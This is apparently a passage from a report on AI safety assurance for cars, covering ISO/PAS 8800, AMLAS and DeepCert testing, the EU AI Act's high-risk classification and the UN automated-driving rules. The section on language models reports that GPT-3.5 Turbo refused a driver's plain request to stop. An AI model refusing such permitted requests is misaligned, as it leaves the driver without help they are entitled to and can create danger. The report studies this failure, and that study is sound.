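If misses were independent from frame to frame, a hundred in a row would be practically impossible. But frames of the same sign are very similar, and a branch or a low sun can cause misses in all of them. Hawkins notes that the system's architect can specify in how many frames the car needs to detect each sign, but the 95% requirement does not include that number. Burton's 2022 paper suggested limiting the number of successive errors, much as Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose specifying dangerous sequences. A better requirement might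 be that, for all but one sign in 10,000, the detector finds the sign in at least ten frames before the car is within 67 m of it.

The limit on false detections also depends on what happens across frames. An error rate of 1% at 25 frames a second allows a false stop sign every four seconds on average. The car must therefore ignore isolated detections, which delays its reaction to real signs.

### AMLAS and the training data

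Hawkins's example closely follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which he and colleagues at York published in 2021. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the six stages of AMLAS. Developers define the scope of the ML component's safety case, write the component's safety requirements, collect data that match those requirements, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and test it in the complete system. Each stage ends with an argument, and the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

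The Swedish team behind SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, believed they were the first outside York to apply the whole method. Their safety case was large even though the operational design domain was very restricted. The team also found that the formula for choosing between trained models contains important safety decisions, because it determines how many false alarms to accept for each additional pedestrian detected.

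AMLAS and the stop-sign example share an author, a sequence of steps and a division of data into development, internal test and verification sets, although Hawkins does not name AMLAS in the example. The match shows that a company can use York's method to meet ISO/PAS 8800. It is weaker evidence that the ISO committee took its requirements from York.

The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes, although the car will drive in the UK. The developers removed signs that do not exist in Britain, merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs. The camera that took the images differed from the car's but had the same resolution and comparable performance. None of the checks that Hawkins lists covers which side of the road the signs stand on, though most German signs are on the right and most British ones on the left.

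The data must also represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, brightness, obscured signs and damaged signs. Hawkins defines three or four levels for each condition, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole data set. Some combinations are impossible, which reduces the number, but others are so rare that the developers had to create images of them, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

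### The haze test

Fog is particularly difficult for the camera in this example, so Hawkins tests for it with DeepCert, a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues presented at SAFECOMP 2021. DeepCert measures how much haze or other realistic disturbance a neural network can tolerate. Drivers can encounter haze, so this is more useful to a safety engineer than the usual robustness tests, which make tiny, artificial changes to pixels.

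A simple way to simulate haze is to blend every pixel x with a haze colour c, so that the new pixel is (1 − ε)x + εc. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 every pixel has the haze colour. Testers increase ε in steps until the network fails. Formal verification can prove that the network's answer for a given image stays the same at every haze level up to some value, including those between the steps.

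The selected model's mAP stayed at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. DeepCert is a SAFECOMP method that produces evidence for an ISO/PAS 8800 requirement, which makes it one of the clearest links between the conference and the standard. However, it is cited in BSI's guidance, and companies can conform to the specification without using it.

The result is also less conclusive than it looks. A level of 0.5 describes an image rather than visibility in metres, and Hawkins does not say which of his fog levels it corresponds to. He wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but does not test human drivers. The developers also used artificial fog in training, so the detector may have learned to cope with artificial fog better than real fog. The title of the SAFECOMP paper refers to image classifiers, which name what is in a picture, whereas this detector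 also has to find the sign. If real fog proves too difficult, Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

### Where the component targets come from

ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements already assigned to the AI system. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object that assigning these requirements is the hardest step for highly automated cars. Their paper describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. They write that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's tolerable risk into targets for its components but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800 starts after this has been done.

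Their own approach estimates the system's failure probability from its structure and the failure probabilities of its parts. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. After allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

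The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog blinded two of them at once in one encounter in 10,000, the combined miss rate would be about ten times higher. Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption for a first analysis, and their full method includes an analysis of dependent failures.

ISO holds that risk analysis belongs to vehicle-level standards, including ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving. This is reasonable, since an AI team cannot decide alone how many missed signs a car can tolerate. But *What's Really Different with AI*, whose authors come from a German university and several companies, also finds that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the system to the AI without providing a method. In his example, Hawkins likewise gives neither the permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles nor the calculation that leads from it to 95% of frames.

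### Language models in cars

A carmaker that buys a large language model from an AI company cannot choose the training data or train the model itself, as the stop-sign developers do. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that ISO/PAS 8800 is not sufficient for such models, especially on value alignment. The specification defines value alignment as behaviour in line with human values and the expected human intent, but covers it in only a few short sections. In the draft from ISO (2024), the annex section "Alignment of intention" is about a page long.

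The measures it suggests include adversarial testing, value specification and reward modelling. For a carmaker, value specification may amount to giving the model written instructions, which nobody has shown to be reliable enough for safety-critical control. Reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements of its answers, is expensive and usually left to the AI company.

The researchers tested four models on 30 requests each in Talk2Drive, open-source software that turns spoken requests into driving commands. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the other three produced a command to stop. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, with an average delay of 1.8 seconds from speech to command. A car at 20 m/s travels 37 m in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds to produce a command.

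The researchers claim only that such failures are possible, which the experiment shows. It does not measure how common they are. The only model that refused was already several years old. A simple program could also recognise the word "stop" and bypass the language model, much as the battery monitor bypasses a bad estimate. That would not help with more ambiguous requests, such as "The front vehicle is weird", which led one model to adjust the speed and the other three to change lanes.

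ISO states in the scope that the specification covers the principles of well-understood machine learning, not the details of particular methods. The objection is therefore stronger about evidence than about values. Much of the evidence in Hawkins's example depends on access to the training data, which the buyer of a closed language model does not have.

### The planned successor

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. It abandoned a plan to split the text into two new publicly available specifications, and closed the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* on 16 March. On 7 October it registered two full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements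 for particular methods, possibly including language models, though ISO has not announced a part on them.

The working group that produced ISO/PAS 8800 also began two technical reports on 2 June 2026. DIN's catalogue lists one on practical applications, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and another, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, that could address the weaknesses of measures such as mAP. The new standards are at an early stage, so the 2024 specification remains current. Under ISO's six-year limit, it must be replaced or withdrawn by the end of 2030.

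## High-risk AI systems: what the EU AI Act asks of vehicles

Unlike ISO/PAS 8800, which is voluntary, the AI Act is legally binding. From 2 August 2028, an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians with a neural network will normally count as a high-risk AI system under the Act. However, the Act's safety requirements can apply to vehicles only through the rules for type-approval, the official certification that a vehicle model meets legal requirements and may be sold. The European Commission has no deadline for adding the requirements to those rules.

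### What counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by someone other than the manufacturer.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

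The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use household gas appliances to show what counts as a safety component. AI that makes combustion more efficient is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not if the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill. According to Erskine-Fox's *When is AI ‘high-risk’?*, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, so the final wording may differ.

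The draft uses "failure" more broadly than ISO 26262 does. It includes false negatives and false positives, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun has failed, even though every part works as designed. An engineer would call this a functional insufficiency and deal with it under ISO 21448. The distinction between the two ISO standards therefore makes little difference to whether a component is high-risk.

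### Emergency braking and route optimisation

Emergency braking qualifies as a safety component on both grounds. It is meant to prevent collisions or make them less severe, and its failure can cause one, for example if the car brakes hard on a clear motorway. Type-approval also appears to count as a third-party assessment, because it involves an authority outside the company and because the special rules for high-risk AI in vehicles in Article 2(2) of the Act would make little sense otherwise.

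Route optimisation usually falls outside the definition, because a slow route only delays the driver. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, clearly distinguishes route optimisation from safety-critical controls.

The distinction is less clear in a driverless car. Suppose the car cannot drive safely in thick fog and the route planner sends it over a foggy mountain pass. The planner's purpose is still efficiency, but its mistake endangers the passengers, much as the combustion software can. If a separate system reliably stops the car from leaving its operational design domain, the same mistake causes only a delay, so the planner is probably not a safety component. The classification can depend on the design of the whole car.

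The hands-off driving feature that the Qualcomm researchers analysed is a similar case. It is designed for comfort and received no safety integrity level under ISO 26262, but it would probably be a safety component under the AI Act because its errors can endanger people.

Classification has also become a topic at SAFECOMP, whose 2026 programme includes *Practical Challenges in AI Risk Classification and Assessment* by Brajovic, Fresz and colleagues. The paper is based on a pilot of an AI sandbox, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. The organisers put it in a session on hazard analysis and risk assessment, which is where work under ISO 26262 begins.

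### Why the requirements do not bind carmakers directly

Section A of Annex I lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. High-risk AI in those products must meet the Act's own requirements as well as those of the product law. Section B lists the laws on vehicles and aircraft and, since July 2026, the law on machinery.

Very little of the Act applies to high-risk AI in Section B products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 2(2), which limits the Act to Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on testing and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other EU laws. Articles 57 to 59, on sandboxes, also apply, but only to the extent that the product law has integrated the Act's high-risk requirements.

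This list omits Articles 9 to 15, which contain those requirements. It also omits the duties of providers in Article 16 and after, and the fines in Article 99. An authority therefore cannot fine a carmaker under the Act for training an emergency braking system on poor data. It could refuse type-approval, but only under vehicle law.

On 2 August 2028, the AI Act's classification rule for AI in products starts to apply, and an emergency braking system becomes high-risk. The full duties start on the same date for AI in Section A products such as lifts, but Article 2(2) still exempts the braking system from them. ERTICO's summary of the 2026 amendment is therefore wrong to give vehicle safety components as an example of AI whose high-risk obligations take effect on that date. AI that manages road traffic comes under Annex III and faces the full duties from 2 December 2027, so AI that controls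 traffic lights could have stricter direct obligations than a car's emergency braking system.

The requirements can still affect carmakers indirectly. Article 109 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the EU law on the general safety of vehicles (European Commission, *Article 109*). When the Commission writes detailed rules under Article 11 of that law, it must now take into account the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act (Chapter III, Section 2). Article 11 concerns automated vehicles, so the added paragraph does not cover emergency braking in a car with a human driver. Article 107 of the AI Act makes a similar addition to the general type-approval regulation. Both additions have applied since 27 July 2026.

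"Take into account" is a weak obligation, because the Commission could copy a requirement, adapt it or conclude that vehicle law already covers it. For machinery, new rules that reflect the high-risk requirements and several provider duties, such as reporting serious incidents, must apply by 2 August 2028. For the other laws in Section B, the amendment's preamble states only that they will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

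The EU's existing rules for type-approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, are two years older than the AI Act. In July 2026, EU legislators still described incorporating the AI requirements into vehicle law as a future step.

### Testing under Article 60a

Article 60a, which the 2026 amendment added, lets member states permit road tests of high-risk AI in vehicles to find out whether the AI meets Articles 8 to 15. A member state that wants to allow these tests must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before putting it into practice. A company must then agree a testing plan with the authority, and its tests must also comply with vehicle law.

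The frameworks must include most of the Act's existing conditions for real-world tests. Qualified people must supervise each test, which can last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why it needs the time. Participants must give informed consent, a requirement that would cover people in the test car but probably not pedestrians who cross in front of it. The amendment leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the AI system's decisions. This omission is sensible for emergency braking, because nobody can reverse a failure to brake in time.

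A carmaker can test whether its AI systems meet requirements that do not yet bind it. The results could help the Commission decide how to adapt those requirements for vehicles.

### Articles 9 to 15 beside ISO/PAS 8800

If the Commission writes the requirements into type-approval rules, companies that already follow ISO/PAS 8800 will have done part of the work of meeting them. The table matches the requirements to the standard by subject, but a match does not make them legally equivalent.

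| AI Act | Nearest part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: manage risks throughout the system's life | AI safety requirements derived from the vehicle's risk analysis; monitoring after release | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 10: use relevant, representative data and check it for bias | Rules for data | Discrimination as a harm in itself |
| Article 11: keep technical documentation | Assurance argument and its evidence | The contents that the Act prescribes for authorities |
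| Article 12: record events automatically | Monitoring after release | A legal duty to build logging into the system |
| Article 13: give users instructions and performance limits | Report of the AI system's limitations to the vehicle engineers | Information for the people who use the system |
| Article 14: allow effective human oversight | No close match; mostly a matter for the encompassing system | The role of the driver or remote operator |
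| Article 15: ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | AI safety requirements and testing | Protection against attacks |

The match is closest on data. Article 10 requires data that suit the place where people will use the system, and the stop-sign developers' German training images did not suit British roads. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that car standards covered AI's dependence on data and its whole life cycle less well than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800 came out a month later with rules on both, so the criticism applies mainly to the older car standards.

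Fundamental rights are the clearest gap. Suppose a detector may miss at most 10 in 10,000 pedestrians, and 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs. If it misses 109 in 10,000 wheelchair users and 9 in 10,000 other people, the average is 10 and the detector meets its safety requirement, but it is about twelve times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as another pedestrian. A careful team could set a separate requirement for wheelchair users under ISO/PAS 8800, because the difference is also a safety problem. Article 10 would require the team to look for such a bias in its data even if the average met the requirement.

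Human oversight is harder to apply to cars. A person cannot approve each emergency stop, because the car has perhaps a second to react. Oversight might instead mean that the driver can cancel a false stop by pressing the accelerator. Whether to allow this is a decision about the whole vehicle, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves such decisions to the vehicle engineers.

Carmakers have a separate standard for cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434. Safety and cybersecurity overlap in AI perception, since someone could put stickers on a stop sign to make a detector miss it. Patel and Jung's SAFECOMP 2026 position paper, *Operational Safety and Cybersecurity Assurance of AI-Based Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, covers both.

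### Why ISO/PAS 8800 gives no presumption of conformity

Companies that must meet Articles 9 to 15 can use harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/PAS 8800 is not a harmonised standard, so it gives no such presumption. A carmaker could still use an ISO/PAS 8800 assurance argument as evidence, but the authority would have to judge it on its merits.

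A presumption of conformity would currently be of little use to carmakers, because Articles 9 to 15 do not bind them directly. The standards are late for the companies that those articles do bind, and the EU's legislators cited this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the laws in Annex I together. Since Annex I includes vehicle law, the request could eventually lead to a European standard for AI in cars. The full International Standards that ISO plans as successors to ISO/PAS 8800 might serve as a basis, but the European standards bodies are not obliged to use them.

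### The UN rules on automated driving

Rules from the United Nations could affect driverless cars sooner than the AI Act's requirements. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that there are two texts, developed in parallel. The UN Regulation is for countries that recognise one another's type-approvals under a 1958 agreement. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

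UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the UN Regulation will take longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU generally treats UN vehicle regulations as mandatory for type-approval but can amend them, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025).

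Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, evidence that their simulations and other tests are credible, and continuous monitoring after release. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data, a requirement similar to the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk.

Vehicle law already uses the idea of unreasonable risk, which also appears in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* quotes UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over, and the EU's 2022 rules. Both require proof that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks to vehicle occupants and other road users".

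The UN rules now include the safety case too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a documented safety case among the requirements, alongside virtual, track and road tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance metric. UL 4600 also relies on a safety case but lets the company set the acceptable level of risk. The UN compares the system with a competent driver, which is more demanding but hard to test. Applying that comparison to low sun would require measuring how often competent drivers miss pedestrians in the same glare.

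The UN rules cover the automated driving system as a whole, whether or not it contains AI, so they do not replace the detailed data requirements in Article 10. They also do not cover emergency braking in a car that a person drives.

At SAFECOMP in September 2026, Ingo Stierand, Birte Neurohr and Björn Koopmann (not the Koopman of UL 4600) presented the position paper *Impact and Challenges of the UN Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The UN forum had adopted the regulation three months earlier, so the paper could influence how people apply or revise it, but not the text as adopted.
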